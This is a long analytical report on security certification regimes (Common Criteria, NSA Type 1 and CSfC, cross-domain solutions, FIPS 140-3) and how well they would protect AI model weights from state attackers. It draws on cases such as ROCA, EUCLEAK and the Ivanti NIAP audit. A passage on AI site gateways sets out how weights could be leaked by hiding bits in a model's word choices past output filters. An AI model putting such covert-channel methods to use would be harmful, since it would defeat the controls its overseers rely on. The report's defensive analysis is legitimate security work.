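In 2017, researchers led by a group at Masaryk University in the Czech Republic announced ROCA, a flaw in a cryptographic library by the German chip maker Infineon. The library generated keys for RSA, a widely used system in which each user has a public key and a private one. An RSA public key contains the product of two large secret primes, and it is secure only if nobody can work out what those primes are. Infineon's library saved time by choosing primes with a special structure. That left far fewer possibilities, so an attacker could recover the primes from the public key alone, without touching the chip.

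The researchers estimated that breaking a 2,048-bit key, a standard size, would take up to about 140 years on a single processor. Renting many computers to share the work would have cost $20,000 to $40,000. The flaw affected identity cards, login tokens and the security chips in many laptops, and it had been present since at least 2012 in products certified at EAL5+. The researchers found the pattern by studying large numbers of keys, without the access to the design and code that the evaluators had.

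*sec-certs* (Janovsky, Jancar et al., 2023) shows how hard it was to trace the damage through composite certificates. In June 2017 an Austrian organisation sent European governments a memo that identified two affected products and the company that assembled them, but not Infineon. Estonia, whose national identity cards used vulnerable chips, learned of the problem only in early September, shortly before local elections in which citizens could vote online with those cards. References in the two products' certificates lead to two Infineon chips, and more than 100 other certificates refer to those chips. None of these certificates covers Estonia's card, which used a different certified chip with the same flawed library, so even someone who followed every reference would have missed it.

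### EUCLEAK: 14 years and about 80 evaluations

In September 2024 Thomas Roche of the French security company NinjaLab published a second flaw in Infineon's cryptographic library, which he called EUCLEAK. It affects ECDSA, another common method of signing data. A chip chooses a fresh secret number for each signature, and anyone who learns that number can calculate the permanent private key from the signature. The time taken by one step of Infineon's calculation varied slightly with the secret number. Roche could detect those differences in the chip's electromagnetic emissions and use them to recover the key.

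An attacker must have physical access to the device for at least a few minutes, open its case, and use equipment that cost Roche about €11,000. Roche demonstrated the attack on a YubiKey 5, a popular login token. The flaw affects tokens in that series with firmware older than version 5.7, which owners cannot update. As far as Roche knew, it also affected every other Infineon security chip that used the library. At a site that holds model weights, a spy could borrow an employee's token, copy its key and return it.

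Roche counted about 80 evaluations between 2010 and 2024 that missed the flaw. All assumed an attacker of at least moderate strength, and most assumed high attack potential, the standard for EAL6 and EAL7. This kind of leak was not new. Janovsky and colleagues discuss two earlier cases, Minerva and TPM-Fail, in which signing times revealed keys, and Patel notes that both affected products certified at high levels. The discovery of ROCA seven years earlier had also given evaluators a reason to look harder at Infineon's library.

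The 80 evaluations that missed the flaw probably shared a blind spot. If each had had even a 5% independent chance of finding it, the chance that all of them missed it would have been under 2%. Many probably covered closely related chips, for which a laboratory can build on earlier results, and the laboratories learn their methods from one another. Another evaluation of the same kind may therefore add much less assurance than the first one did.

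ROCA and EUCLEAK show that a chip certified at these levels cannot be the only barrier between a state attacker and a key that protects model weights. Evaluation may still have removed other flaws, since laboratories report weaknesses to the developer, who can fix them before the certificate is issued without the public hearing of them. Companies may also design more carefully because they expect an examination.

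### Counting flaws across thousands of certificates

To look beyond individual cases, Janovsky and colleagues collected the public documents for 5,356 Common Criteria certificates, 1,631 of them active. They wrote software to match each product to entries in the US government's National Vulnerability Database by maker, product name and version number. When they checked the matches for 100 certificates by hand, 89% were correct.

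They found 3,114 known vulnerabilities in 362 certified products, about 7% of the total. The other 93% may also have had flaws, because the software could match only 684 certificates to any product in the database. The flaws were similar in kind to those in open-source software, and memory errors were the most common. About 41% of the vulnerabilities were public before the product received its certificate. However, the matching may count some repaired products as vulnerable, since it treats a flaw in version 5.1 as also present in version 5.1.2.

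The researchers then used a rank correlation to test whether products that had met stricter requirements had fewer or less severe flaws. A correlation of −1 would mean they always did, and 0 would mean there was no relationship.

| Requirement | Correlation with number of flaws | Correlation with average severity |
|---|---|---|
| Overall EAL | −0.02 | −0.28 |
| Vulnerability analysis | −0.08 | −0.34 |
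| Independent testing | −0.05 | −0.29 |
| Test coverage | −0.03 | −0.33 |
| Version control | −0.08 | −0.35 |

Stricter requirements were barely correlated with the number of flaws but modestly correlated with lower severity. The correlation with severity was −0.28, so the EAL accounts for about 8% of the variation in severity rankings. Evaluation may not have caused even this difference, because vendors tend to seek high levels for small, simple products, which might have had milder flaws anyway.

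The results also provide little evidence about EAL6, because the researchers had to leave smart cards out of the comparison. They found only two distinct flaws in smart cards, ROCA in 16 certified products and a leak called Titan in seven. They also observed that the smart-card industry does not rely on the public database to report flaws. The absence of entries for a chip is therefore poor evidence that it is secure.

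The study also examined 25 cases in which a vendor updated a certificate after a flaw appeared. In one case, the vendor left the vulnerable feature in the product and instructed users to keep it switched off. In another, the vendor fixed three flaws three years after certification, although they had been public before it. Several vendors argued that a flaw lay outside the evaluation boundary and gave their reasons only in a confidential report.

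### The missing evidence

Statistics on public flaws cover only what evaluators missed, so better ones would not settle the argument with certification's defenders. The evidence on what evaluators caught is in the laboratories' confidential reports. National schemes could publish how many weaknesses each evaluation found, their severity and how many the developer fixed, without describing the weaknesses themselves. If a typical EAL6 evaluation led the developer to fix several serious flaws, the defenders would have a strong case even after EUCLEAK.

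Such counts would still not show what share of flaws evaluators find. To measure that, a scheme could commission test chips with known flaws, including a timing leak like EUCLEAK, and send them to several laboratories without telling them what to look for. The share of planted flaws they found would be the detection rate. The same laboratories could also spend equal time attacking certified chips and similar chips that had never been evaluated. If the uncertified chips were no easier to break, it would be hard to argue that evaluation had made the certified ones safer.

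## NSA approval of encryption products and its commercial alternative

The NSA breaks foreign codes and protects American ones, so its examiners know more than a commercial laboratory about how a state attacks an encryption device. The agency approves encryption for classified information in two ways. It can examine a purpose-built device in depth and certify it as a Type 1 product. Under its Commercial Solutions for Classified (CSfC) program, it can instead accept two commercial products that encrypt the same data one after the other.

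### How a device becomes a Type 1 product

Curtiss-Wright's *Data-At-Rest Encryption Series* (2023) gives one of the more detailed public accounts of Type 1 certification. The company sells CSfC products and storage systems that contain Type 1 devices.

The process normally begins with a sponsor, such as a large military program that needs the device. The sponsor pays for development and certification and brings in the NSA, which then works with the manufacturer. The requirements depend on how secret the data is and whether the device will be left unattended. An encryptor on an unmanned aircraft, for example, has to protect its data with nobody present to shut it down. The NSA has approved one storage encryptor, the KG-204, for Top Secret data and unattended use. It has approved an older model, the DAR-400E, only for data up to Secret.

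The NSA's tests and formal analysis cover the cryptography, the device's other security functions and its resistance to tampering. An encryptor with a perfect algorithm can still leak data if a broken part lets it out before encryption, so the analysis has to cover failures as well as normal operation. Public documents do not describe these tests.

The agency also checks for emanations, the stray radio and electrical signals from which a nearby listener might reconstruct data. This field is known as TEMPEST. In a separate NSA program for low-emission equipment, for example, a company had to show that its product met a national laboratory standard and that its manufacturing controls were suitable, according to an NSA page archived in 2012.

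The NSA examines how securely Type 1 products are made and distributed, since a spy could alter a sound design in the factory or on the way to the customer.

The approval applies only when the device holds the right keys. Some devices generate their own, while others, including the KG-204, use classified keys supplied by the NSA. Many Type 1 devices are "controlled cryptographic items". They are often shipped through a special distribution system, in which a named custodian at each site is personally accountable for every item. Other models have lighter rules. ASDNews' *GDMS' New TACLANE-C175N CHVP Encryptor Receives NSA Certification* (2022) describes one that is approved for data up to Secret but is not a controlled item.

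The security requirements and some of the algorithms are classified. An outsider can learn that the NSA approved a device for a certain level of secrecy, but not which attacks the examiners tried or which weaknesses they accepted. By contrast, the EAL7 data diode has a public Security Target and certification report. An AI company that relied on a Type 1 device would have to trust the NSA's judgement. It would have some reason to, because the US government depends on these devices for its own secrets, whereas a Common Criteria laboratory works for the vendor. But the company could not measure how often the NSA misses a flaw.

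### A 400-gigabit encryptor

The TACLANE E-Series shows how long approval can take for equipment fast enough to link data centres. In May 2022, General Dynamics (2022) announced an NSA contract to design, develop, test and deliver the TACLANE-ES400, a 400-gigabit-per-second encryptor. At that speed, two terabytes of model weights would cross the link in 40 seconds. The encryptor would protect the weights from someone tapping the cable, but it encrypts whatever the site sends, including data an intruder has made a server send.

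Seventeen months later, General Dynamics Mission Systems announced in *TACLANE ES-10 High Speed Ethernet Encryptor KG185A* (2023) that the NSA had certified the first model in the series, the slower ES10. The company expected the 100-gigabit and 400-gigabit models to follow soon, so the model named in the contract took longer than 17 months to certify.

Two earlier encryptors provide a comparison. ViaSat introduced the KG-142 (Lightwave, *ViaSat takes Ethernet encryption to 100 Gbps*, 2016), which was later certified (Via Satellite, 2017). General Dynamics presented the TACLANE-Nano, a small encryptor for mobile use (General Dynamics, 2018), and later announced that the NSA had certified it (General Dynamics, *Taclane Nano Press Release 2019*, 2019).

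| Encryptor | First public milestone | Certification reported | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| KG-142 | Product introduced, 18 August 2016 | 29 March 2017 | 7 months |
| TACLANE-Nano | Working product presented, 31 October 2018 | 8 October 2019 | 11 months |
| TACLANE-ES10 | Contract for the series announced, 17 May 2022 | 26 October 2023 | 17 months |

The two shorter intervals probably leave out much of the work, because companies tend to present a device when it is nearly ready. The TACLANE-Nano was already carrying live traffic when General Dynamics presented it. Curtiss-Wright writes that certification alone often takes 18 months or longer, but also cites a developer who gave 18 months to two years for development and certification combined. All these figures come from vendors or press reports of their announcements. A sponsor starting from nothing should probably plan for about two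 years, and longer for an unusual design.

A Type 1 certification does not expire unless someone discovers a vulnerability, but changing the device means paying for more engineering. Viasat upgraded the KG-142 to meet a new NSA interoperability standard and announced the upgraded device's certification almost four years after the first (Viasat, 2021). That pace is tolerable for a device with one stable function.

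### Two commercial layers instead of one deep examination

CSfC is based on the principle that two ordinary products, properly configured and layered, can adequately protect classified data. NSA policy makes CSfC the first option to consider, although the NSA states that CSfC has not replaced Type 1.

The agency publishes approved designs, called capability packages, for four uses: mobile devices, wireless networks on a campus, connections between sites, and stored data. In the design for connections between sites, an inner encryptor at the first site encrypts the traffic, and an outer encryptor encrypts the result before it leaves the building. Two matching devices at the second site remove the layers in reverse order. An attacker who defeats the outer encryptor obtains only data that the inner one has encrypted.

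Customers choose both products from the NSA's *CSfC Components List*. Before the NSA lists a product, the vendor must get it through a Common Criteria evaluation and sign an agreement to fix vulnerabilities promptly. The NSA also considers the vendor's supply chain, foreign ownership and record of fixing flaws. For some kinds of product, it requires vendors to meet certain security requirements that are optional in an ordinary evaluation.

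Before using the system, the customer must register it with the NSA, which confirms that it complies with the design, as NSA's *Solution Registration* explains. Registrations expire, and a customer who renews must comply with the latest version of the design, which the NSA reviews twice a year. An early version of NSA's *CSFC Customer Handbook*, archived in 2013, provided for annual reassessment. The agency now sends reminders 120, 60 and 30 days before a registration expires.

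The NSA accepts the risk inherent in the design, while the customer's authorizing official ensures that the installed system follows the design and continues to do so. Customers test and install patches under their own rules and the terms of the design.

| | Type 1 | CSfC |
|---|---|---|
| Layers of encryption | One | Two |
| Main examination of the product | By the NSA, against classified requirements | By a commercial laboratory, against public requirements |
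| Time | Certification often takes 18 months or longer, according to Curtiss-Wright | The customer can have a system in use in "months, not years", according to the NSA |
| Renewal | Only if someone finds a vulnerability | Periodic re-registration |

The phrase "months, not years" comes from NSA's current *CSfC Customer Handbook*. CSfC saves this time by examining each product less deeply and relying on the second layer to cover what the laboratory misses. Layering also helps when someone finds a flaw in one product, since the other can keep protecting the data while the customer patches the flaw.

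The benefit depends on the two layers failing independently. If an attacker has an independent 10% chance of breaking each product, the chance of breaking both is 1%. If there is also a 3% chance of a single weakness that defeats both layers, such as a flaw in a shared software library or a bribed administrator who manages both devices, the total risk rises to about 4%, most of it from the shared weakness. These numbers are invented, but they show why a third or fourth layer might add little.

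The NSA originally required the two layers to come from different manufacturers. It now also accepts two products from one company if their code, cryptographic libraries, hardware and development teams are different enough. The company must also show that the supply-chain risk is no greater than with two vendors. Samsung, for instance, has approval to supply both layers on some of its phones. The NSA still accepts different manufacturers as sufficient evidence of independence, but two manufacturers may buy the same chip or use the same library. Infineon's flawed library, for example, ended up in products sold under many names, including certified ones.

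### What NIAP examines in 180 days

Each CSfC component usually gets its evaluation from NIAP, which the NSA runs. US policy also requires agencies to choose from NIAP's list when they buy commercial products for national security systems, so vendors not on the list lose those sales.

NIAP no longer grades products by EAL. Under exact conformance, it evaluates every product in a category against the same Protection Profile, which makes products easier to compare and evaluations shorter. According to the NSA, an evaluation can take less than 90 days and must not exceed 180, while INTEGRITY-178B's evaluation took at least three years.

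A short evaluation can still miss a lot, as the Defense Department's Office of Inspector General found when it investigated two products from the company Ivanti (*The National Information Assurance Partnership's Evaluation and Certification Process*, 2025). One of the products, Connect Secure, is a virtual private network (VPN), which gives remote workers an encrypted connection to their office network.

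The laboratory searched public records for known flaws in October 2023 and finished its reports on 15 December. On 10 January 2024 Ivanti disclosed two serious flaws, which attackers could use to bypass the login, steal passwords and stay in the network. The NSA issued an emergency directive about them on 29 January. The laboratory searched again on 6 February and did limited retesting with Ivanti's patches installed. Two days later Ivanti disclosed a fifth flaw. It also released replacement patches because attackers were still breaking in. NIAP certified both products on 23 February. NIAP officials told the auditors they had not known about the fifth flaw or the reason for the new patches.

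The laboratory had not tested the VPN, because Ivanti had chosen the general profile for network devices instead of the one for VPNs. The rules allowed this, though more than 97% of the VPNs on NIAP's list had gone through the VPN profile. The list did not clearly show which features the laboratory had tested, so a buyer had to work that out from the evaluation documents.

The auditors warned NIAP in May 2024, but both products were still on the list in July 2025. NIAP then removed the versions it had certified in 2024 and kept newer ones it had certified in June 2025. It has since agreed to search for new flaws just before certifying a product and to list untested features. The case shows that one NIAP certificate gives little assurance against a state attacker, which is why CSfC needs the second layer.

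### The missing American route to EAL6 and EAL7

A US vendor cannot get an EAL6 or EAL7 certificate from NIAP. The Protection Profile fixes how deeply the laboratory examines the product, and exact conformance prevents the vendor from adding stricter requirements. The NSA withdrew its high-assurance profile for separation kernels in 2011.

The vendor can go to a foreign scheme, such as the Dutch one that certified Fox's diode, but the United States has no obligation to recognise the result at that level. NIAP can accept a foreign evaluation that uses one of its approved profiles. The NSA also recommends that contracts require vendors to have their products validated against the matching profile, if one exists. An American buyer may therefore value a foreign EAL6 certificate but still require the NIAP evaluation.

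The NSA still offers Type 1 certification for encryption products, and it can study other high-assurance products as parts of a particular government system. In both cases the government does the deeper examination internally, and the vendor gets no public EAL6 or EAL7 certificate to show an AI company.

### Encryptors fit, accelerators do not

Both NSA programs suit the links between AI data centres. A network encryptor is a separate device with a narrow function, so the software on the cluster can change without affecting it. The CSfC list already includes Ethernet encryption devices from Cisco, Juniper, Nokia and Ciena. The draft SL5 standard also calls for two encryptors in series, although Thiergart and colleagues leave open whether even that would stop a state attacker.

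CSfC's design for stored data is less useful for model weights. It protects a device that is switched off or that nobody has logged in to, so it would hinder someone who stole a drive but would not protect weights that a running server has already decrypted.

An AI company may also have trouble joining either program. Type 1 devices are available to the US government, its contractors and organisations it sponsors, and export rules may keep them out of data centres in countries such as France or Japan. CSfC serves the owners of national security systems. A private company could copy the published designs and buy the listed products, but the NSA would not register its cluster or accept any of the risk unless the cluster became part of such a system.

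As of September 2026, the CSfC list has no category for AI accelerators. It has headings for general-purpose computing platforms and operating systems, but no products under either.

The closest match is NIAP's *Protection Profile for General-Purpose Computing Platforms* (2026), which covers servers, desktop computers and laptops. It counts graphics processing units (GPUs), which most AI clusters use as accelerators, among a platform's usual components and covers their firmware. Its central requirement is that a platform must not run firmware changed outside the authorized update process. An evaluation against this profile could therefore provide evidence about how an AI server starts. It would not cover the operating system, applications or cluster software, and the profile excludes direct attacks by one customer's software on another's.

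The profile also excludes several routes of attack that a state might take. Evaluators assume that the manufacturer's master signing key is safe, that nobody has tampered with the hardware before delivery, and that developers and administrators are not hostile. They also assume that the manufacturer promptly fixes known firmware flaws and that administrators install the updates. A site that installed these updates would soon be running firmware that the laboratory had never examined.

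A GPU sold separately probably could not use this profile, which requires a platform that can host an operating system, a virtualization system or more than one application. Since February 2025 NIAP has also required the profile to cover a product's core function, which it defines as "the primary purpose for which a product is marketed", as quoted in atsec's *Understanding the Update to NIAP Policy Letter #12*. A GPU's primary purpose is fast calculation, so a vendor could not satisfy the rule by submitting only the GPU's secure start-up feature.

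A vendor might have more success certifying the small security chip or block that holds an accelerator's keys. DSC-iTC's *collaborative Protection Profile for Dedicated Security Component* (2025), written by a group that includes Google, Samsung, two laboratories and the American and British schemes, covers such components. A certificate would be evidence about how the component stores and uses keys, but the weights would still be exposed to flaws in the much larger processor that decrypts them and runs the model.

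## Cross-domain baseline testing of devices between classified networks

Encryptors protect data traveling between two sites that trust each other. A site that holds secrets must also send some data to networks it does not trust, and bring data in without letting in an attack. A cross-domain solution is a device that controls what passes between such networks. US government testers examine these devices in a laboratory and again after installation, and each site must renew its approval every year.

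Adam (2024) contrasts cross-domain solutions with firewalls in a Pentagon briefing, *Fundamentals of Cross Domain Solutions (CDS)*. A firewall usually connects networks of the same classification and forwards the packets its rules permit. Instead of forwarding packets, a cross-domain solution extracts the content, such as an e-mail or a file, inspects it, and sends on only what the rules allow.

The most common kind of cross-domain device lets someone on a secret network operate a computer on a less secret one. It sends keystrokes and mouse movements to that computer and returns a picture of its screen, without transferring any files. Transfer devices move files and messages in one or both directions, so their security depends on filters.

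### A file on its way out

Suppose an analyst on a secret network wants to send an unclassified report to a police force. The report is a Word document with a photograph and an embedded spreadsheet. The analyst has forgotten that the spreadsheet has a hidden column of informants' names and that the photograph file records where it was taken.

X-ARBITOR, a transfer device from the US Air Force Research Laboratory (AFRL) and the contractor Peraton, handles files that have other files embedded in them. According to AFRL's *X-ARBITOR* (2021), the device separates a spreadsheet from the document that contains it, then any picture from the spreadsheet, and so on until nothing embedded remains. It sends each part to filters for that part's format.

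A filter typically begins by parsing the part, checking it against the rules of its format and rejecting anything that does not fit. It then checks the content against the site's policy, for example by searching for classification markings, and removes what the policy forbids, here the hidden column and the location. Finally, the device builds a new document from the cleaned parts, leaving out any data hidden in unused areas of the original file.

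X-ARBITOR uses cryptography to enforce the order of the filters, and its policies carry digital signatures. Both measures make it harder for an intruder inside the device to skip a check or loosen a rule.

A cross-domain device's filters cannot detect when an innocent-looking sentence reveals a secret. Where the filters are inadequate, the Department of Defense's *Cross Domain (CD) Policy* (2015) requires a trained person to open and review the file, with a record traceable to the sender.

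### Raise the Bar and the baseline list

The National Cross Domain Strategy and Management Office (NCDSMO), part of the NSA, sets the requirements for these devices and oversees their testing. It also tracks threats to them, according to NSA's *National Cross Domain Strategy & Management Office*. Its Raise the Bar requirements apply to every cross-domain solution that protects classified US information and to those sold for export. The NSA keeps the detailed text on restricted government sites, but public descriptions and approved products give a fair idea of the design it wants.

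*Learn About Cross Domain Solutions*, by Owl Cyber Defense, which makes these devices, lists as design principles that filters should be redundant, always invoked and impossible to bypass. Like CSfC's two layers of encryption, the redundant filters need to fail independently, so a device might check every JPEG image twice, using code from two suppliers in separate processes.

Some devices also enforce the direction of data flow in hardware. The XD Bridge ST, which completed its laboratory assessment in November 2025, contains a data diode, according to Owl Cyber Defense's *Owl’s XD Bridge ST™ Achieves National Cross Domain Strategy and Management Office* (2025). Even if an attacker took over the filtering software, the diode would prevent data from flowing back.

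Isolation limits the damage if a malicious file takes over the filter that reads it. X-ARBITOR confines its components with SELinux, a Linux feature that restricts what each program can access. The NSA's standards also cover remote management and monitoring, which let a central team watch many devices. But a management connection is another way into the device, so it needs its own protection.

X-ARBITOR runs on Red Hat Enterprise Linux, a general-purpose operating system that NIAP has evaluated. X-ARBITOR's trusted computing base therefore includes millions of lines of code, far more than a certified diode's. Confinement and redundant filters make the system less dependent on any one part of that code, but nobody has examined all of it to the depth that EAL6 or EAL7 requires.

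Devices that meet the requirements go on the NCDSMO's baseline list. US military organisations must normally choose from this list, but they must first consider a shared service run by a central provider. The Defense Information Systems Agency (DISA) manages the military's long-distance networks. Its *Defense Information System Network (DISN) Connection Process Guide (CPG)* (2020) explains that the Pentagon suspended most new stand-alone devices in October 2018, with exemptions for cases such as equipment in combat vehicles.

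### From sponsor to installed device

An organisation that needs a cross-domain solution starts with its agency's cross-domain office, which looks for an existing service or product. If none fits, the organisation can sponsor a new one. The device's programme office must then confirm in writing that money is available to maintain it.

Owl Cyber Defense's *Cross Domain Solution Assessment & Authorization* describes the next steps more fully than the government's public documents do. The vendor writes a detailed design and maps it to the requirements, often through several rounds of revision. The NCDSMO reviews the design and assigns the device to a certified laboratory. One readiness review then checks the paperwork and confirms that the device works, and another sets the scope of the tests and the staff needed.

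In the laboratory-based assessment, testers check whether the security functions work as the design describes. The NSA conducts or oversees penetration testing, in which skilled attackers look for unknown flaws and try to defeat the protections, and the result is a risk rating. The Department of Defense requires the developer to deal with every high-risk finding before site testing begins. The NCDSMO places the device on the baseline list only after the laboratory has verified its functions and security.

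A listed device still has to pass a site-based assessment, because even a good filter can give little protection to a badly configured network. Testers examine the device with its real connections and settings, and sometimes a team simulates an attack. An advisory board then rates the overall risk. A working group either decides whether to allow the connection or refers the case to a senior committee.

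The board combines the device's technical rating with the sensitivity of the data and the threat from whoever is at the other end of the link, a step with no equivalent in Common Criteria certification. The same device can therefore be acceptable between two allied headquarters but not on a link to a less trusted network.

| Stage | Published duration | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Design and design review | No figure, but typically the longest phase | Owl Cyber Defense |
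| Readiness reviews | No figure | Owl Cyber Defense |
| Laboratory-based assessment | 6 to 9 months | Owl Cyber Defense |
| Site-based assessment | 2 weeks, within a 90-day window | DISA |
| Risk decision | Boards meet monthly and need requests 14 days ahead | DISA |
| Building a new device | At least 2 to 5 years, at a cost of millions of dollars | Adam |

X-ARBITOR took longer in the laboratory than its developers expected. On 10 September 2020, Peraton's *X-ARBITOR Cross Domain Solution Enters LBSA Testing Phase* (2020) forecast that the assessment would end around January 2021. Peraton (2021) announced the pass and the listing on 25 August, more than 11 months after the first announcement, without explaining the delay. The interval includes any wait between passing and listing, though that wait may be short. For example, when Owl's XD Vision passed in May 2025, Intelligence Community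 News' *Owl Cyber Defense XD Vision earns NCDSMO certification* reported that the listing should follow within weeks.

As with Type 1 certification, outsiders can learn little more than that a device passed. Owl, whose business depends on this process, describes the laboratory assessment as unusually opaque.

### Patches, new filters and retirement

A site must keep patching its cross-domain solution for as long as the device is in use, and only the vendor supplies the patches. Adam lists several kinds of test for changed devices. A full assessment covers every feature, including those the customer does not plan to use. A "delta" assessment covers all changes since the last test, a regression assessment covers fixes for problems found in earlier testing, and a separate test covers rule sets.

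Under the 2015 policy, a device needs a new laboratory assessment if it gains a new filter or its security configuration changes significantly. The laboratory can assess only the security controls that the change affects and can reuse earlier results.

The site has its own procedure for patching or upgrading an installed device. DISA treats the change as a new request, which skips the first review and goes straight to the risk assessment. If the advisory board has accepted a patch as minor, the site only updates its record. For upgrades to operating devices, the working group sometimes allows 30 days of use immediately after the site test so that service continues while officials review the results.

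This handles the R40's dilemma better than leaving the site to choose between an uncertified patch and a known flaw, but it still depends on significant changes being rare. A vendor that altered its filters every two weeks would need a new laboratory assessment each time, and the boards meet only once a month.

X-ARBITOR is designed to make it easier to add a data format, which is a common change. An engineer writes a schema, a precise description of how the data is laid out, without changing the device's code. Reviewers then have less to read, but a careless schema can let through data that the old rules would have stopped, so the change still needs a new test.

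Once the boards have approved a filter on a shared service's central device, the provider can add customers without a new board review if those customers send the same types of data between the same networks through the same version of the filter. Any change to the filter requires a new board review.

A device moves to a "sunset list" when its components lose support, a newer version replaces it, nobody needs its function any more, or it has security problems serious enough to justify immediate removal. A site that wants to keep using a listed device must ask for an exception and submit a plan to replace it. The site should apply at least a year before a scheduled retirement.

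Raise the Bar made many older designs harder to keep in use but did not remove them all at once. Green Hills Software says it was first published in 2018. In January 2022 a White House memorandum required agencies to report their progress towards compliance and any lack of funding that prevented it, so the transition was incomplete more than three years later. DISA's guide allows the working group to renew some sunset devices each year if their risk rating has not changed.

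AFRL and Peraton responded by redesigning their product from scratch. Airforce Technology describes X-ARBITOR as the successor to the older ISSE family of devices, which AFRL had supported for more than 25 years. The new device can still work with applications written for ISSE, which spares customers some of the cost of switching. According to Owl Cyber Defense's *A Brief Note on Raise the Bar and One-Way Transfer*, the requirements also affected prices and performance and drove some vendors out of the market. Owl sells compliant devices, so it may gain from their departure. The baseline and sunset lists are on restricted networks, so outsiders cannot count the products that disappeared.

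The NCDSMO updates Raise the Bar every year to reflect new threats and newly found weaknesses, so a device can fall behind the requirements without changing. This is inconvenient for vendors, but it is appropriate for defending against a threat like the SL5 attacker, whose methods also improve.

### The gateway of an AI site

The regime fits one part of a site that holds model weights, the gateway between the protected cluster and everything else. The gateway has a narrow function, and engineers can change the cluster's software without changing the gateway. An access device could let researchers inside the site read outside web pages as pictures, with no web content entering their own machines. A transfer device could carry questions in and answers out. The site-based assessment would also catch installation mistakes that a product certificate leaves the owner to find.

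An AI company would need a government sponsor and access to restricted requirements to go through this process, and the Pentagon's boards decide only on connections that involve military networks. Export controls on cross-domain solutions would also complicate their use in data centres abroad. The company could copy the method, with its own laboratory tests and site inspections, but it would have to find someone independent to make the risk decision. If its service were open to the public, it would be connecting its network to the internet, which is about the riskiest connection a board could consider.

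The filters work best on data whose format leaves little freedom, such as a position report with a fixed field for latitude, but a model's answer can be almost any text. A filter can confirm that the answer is valid text of a permitted length and contains no forbidden words, but it cannot rule out a hidden message in the choice of words.

An intruder on the cluster could leak the model's weights by hiding one bit in each word of its answers, for example by choosing between synonyms, while an accomplice outside collects all the answers. Two terabytes of weights contain 16 trillion bits, so the theft would take about 44 years if the site sends out a billion words a day, and 16 days if it sends out a trillion. A trillion words is about six terabytes of text, which a gateway could carry in a day at an average of roughly 0.6 gigabits per second. The site would therefore have to limit the total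 output as well as filter it.

Human review would not close this gap. A reviewer who reads 250 words a minute for eight hours gets through 120,000 words, so checking a billion words a day would take more than 8,000 reviewers, and few of them would notice a suspicious pattern of synonyms. Review is more practical for the occasional document or piece of source code that an employee needs to take out.

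Code has a strict grammar, so a filter can parse it, but a program that parses correctly can still be malicious. New drivers and firmware entering the site pose the same problem. The gateway can verify the supplier's signature, which shows where a driver came from. But it cannot strip the driver down and rebuild it as it would a Word document, because it cannot determine which instructions are safe to remove.

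Tensors, the arrays of numbers that a model computes with, are even harder to inspect. A filter could check that a tensor has the declared size and number format, but weights are also stored as tensors, and a stolen block of weights could look just like legitimate intermediate results. A site that split one model's work between two networks would have to pass tensors between them constantly and at high speed.

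Fast cross-domain solutions are also still being researched, at least for small devices. The Missile Defense Agency's *High-efficiency, High-Performance Cross Domain Solution (CDS) for Unattended Applications* seeks one that handles 100 gigabits per second on less than 12 watts, for settings such as space. A data centre has more power to spare, but a gateway that fast would itself be a danger at a site that guards model weights, because two terabytes could cross it in 160 seconds. It makes more sense to keep tensors inside the protected network and let only text and a few well-defined formats out.

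The site-based assessment covers the configuration and security controls of the network around the device, and officials review that network's security before they approve the connection. But neither step includes a laboratory examination of the accelerators' firmware, their drivers or the software that schedules work across thousands of machines. An intruder in any of these could read the weights in memory, and even a perfect gateway could stop the theft only if the intruder tried to send the weights through it.

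## The NVIDIA H100: one finished validation and the software left outside it

In July 2026 NVIDIA's H100, a GPU that many companies use to train and run AI models, completed validation under FIPS 140-3. This is the US and Canadian government standard for the part of a product that does its cryptography. The validation covers much less than an EAL6 evaluation would, but it is the best public evidence of how long a modern GPU takes to get through an official process.

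### Levels, modules and the path to a certificate

FIPS 140-3 applies to cryptographic modules. A module is the hardware, software or firmware, within a boundary the vendor draws, that encrypts data, signs messages or handles keys. It can be a whole device, one block of a chip or a software library. The standard's four levels differ mainly in how the module must deal with physical attack. The examples below come from *Cryptographic Testing*, a certificate list from the testing company atsec.

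| Level | Main requirement | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Approved algorithms that work correctly, with no special physical protection | The cryptographic functions of Red Hat's Linux kernel |
| 2 | Visible evidence if someone tampers with the module | A Rambus block that chip makers build into their own chips |
| 3 | Stronger resistance to tampering, and identification of individual operators | An IDEMIA identity card |
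| 4 | Detection of tampering from any direction, and protection against abnormal voltage and temperature | An IBM card that stores keys for servers |

The H100 passed at Level 2, which requires that tampering leave evidence. In a data centre with thousands of GPUs, that evidence helps only if someone regularly looks for it.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) runs the validation programme with Canada's cyber security agency. A vendor hires an accredited laboratory to test the module and can ask NIST to include the module on a public list of those under test. NIST's *IUT List* (2026) describes the list as a marketing service, and NIST does not know when a laboratory will finish. Once the laboratory submits its report, the module moves to a second list, of modules in process. NIST reviews the report and issues a certificate after the laboratory has answered NIST's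 comments.

The certificate applies to particular versions. In August 2025, for example, NIST (2025) listed a module from Privoro with one hardware version and one firmware version.

Vendors therefore have a reason to draw the boundary narrowly. In *wolfCrypt FIPS 140-3 Available Now*, wolfSSL advertises a module that contains only the cryptographic algorithms, so that customers can update the company's other code while keeping the validated part. This narrow boundary makes the certificate last longer, but it excludes the code where, according to wolfSSL, most bugs and vulnerabilities occur.

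### Twenty-nine months from listing to certificate

The H100 entered NIST's list of modules under test on 22 February 2024, according to a copy of the list saved in sec-certs' *FIPS 140 IUT snapshot* (2025). A later sec-certs copy shows it still there in mid-October 2025. By 10 February 2026 the report had reached NIST and was waiting for a reviewer, according to sec-certs' *FIPS 140 MIP snapshot* (2026). Sec-certs recorded the module as under review on 25 July and, a day later, at the stage where NIST settles the remaining comments.

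*NVIDIA FIPS Validates H100 Tensor Core GPU*, an announcement by Corsec, the consultancy that worked with NVIDIA, gives the certificate number as 5446 but no date. atsec dates certificate 5445 to 28 July 2026, and ExecutiveBiz reported that the security company Thales announced certificate 5450 on 29 July. If NIST issued the numbers in order, the H100's certificate dates from 28 or 29 July, about 887 days after the first listing.

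The laboratory stage took at least two-thirds of that time. The module was on the earlier list for about 20 months or more, and NIST then had the report for between five and a half and nine and a half months. It is unclear how much of the laboratory stage was spent on testing, because a listing requires only a contract and the delivery of the module and its documents to the laboratory. NVIDIA may have spent part of the time fixing problems or revising the firmware.

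NVIDIA announced Blackwell, the generation after the H100's, in March 2024, less than a month after the H100 entered the list. On 21 August 2026, about three weeks after the H100 received its certificate, NIST added a module to its queue for Vera, the server processor NVIDIA pairs with Rubin, its next generation of GPUs. A company that bought the newest accelerators throughout this period would have owned very few that the certificate covers.

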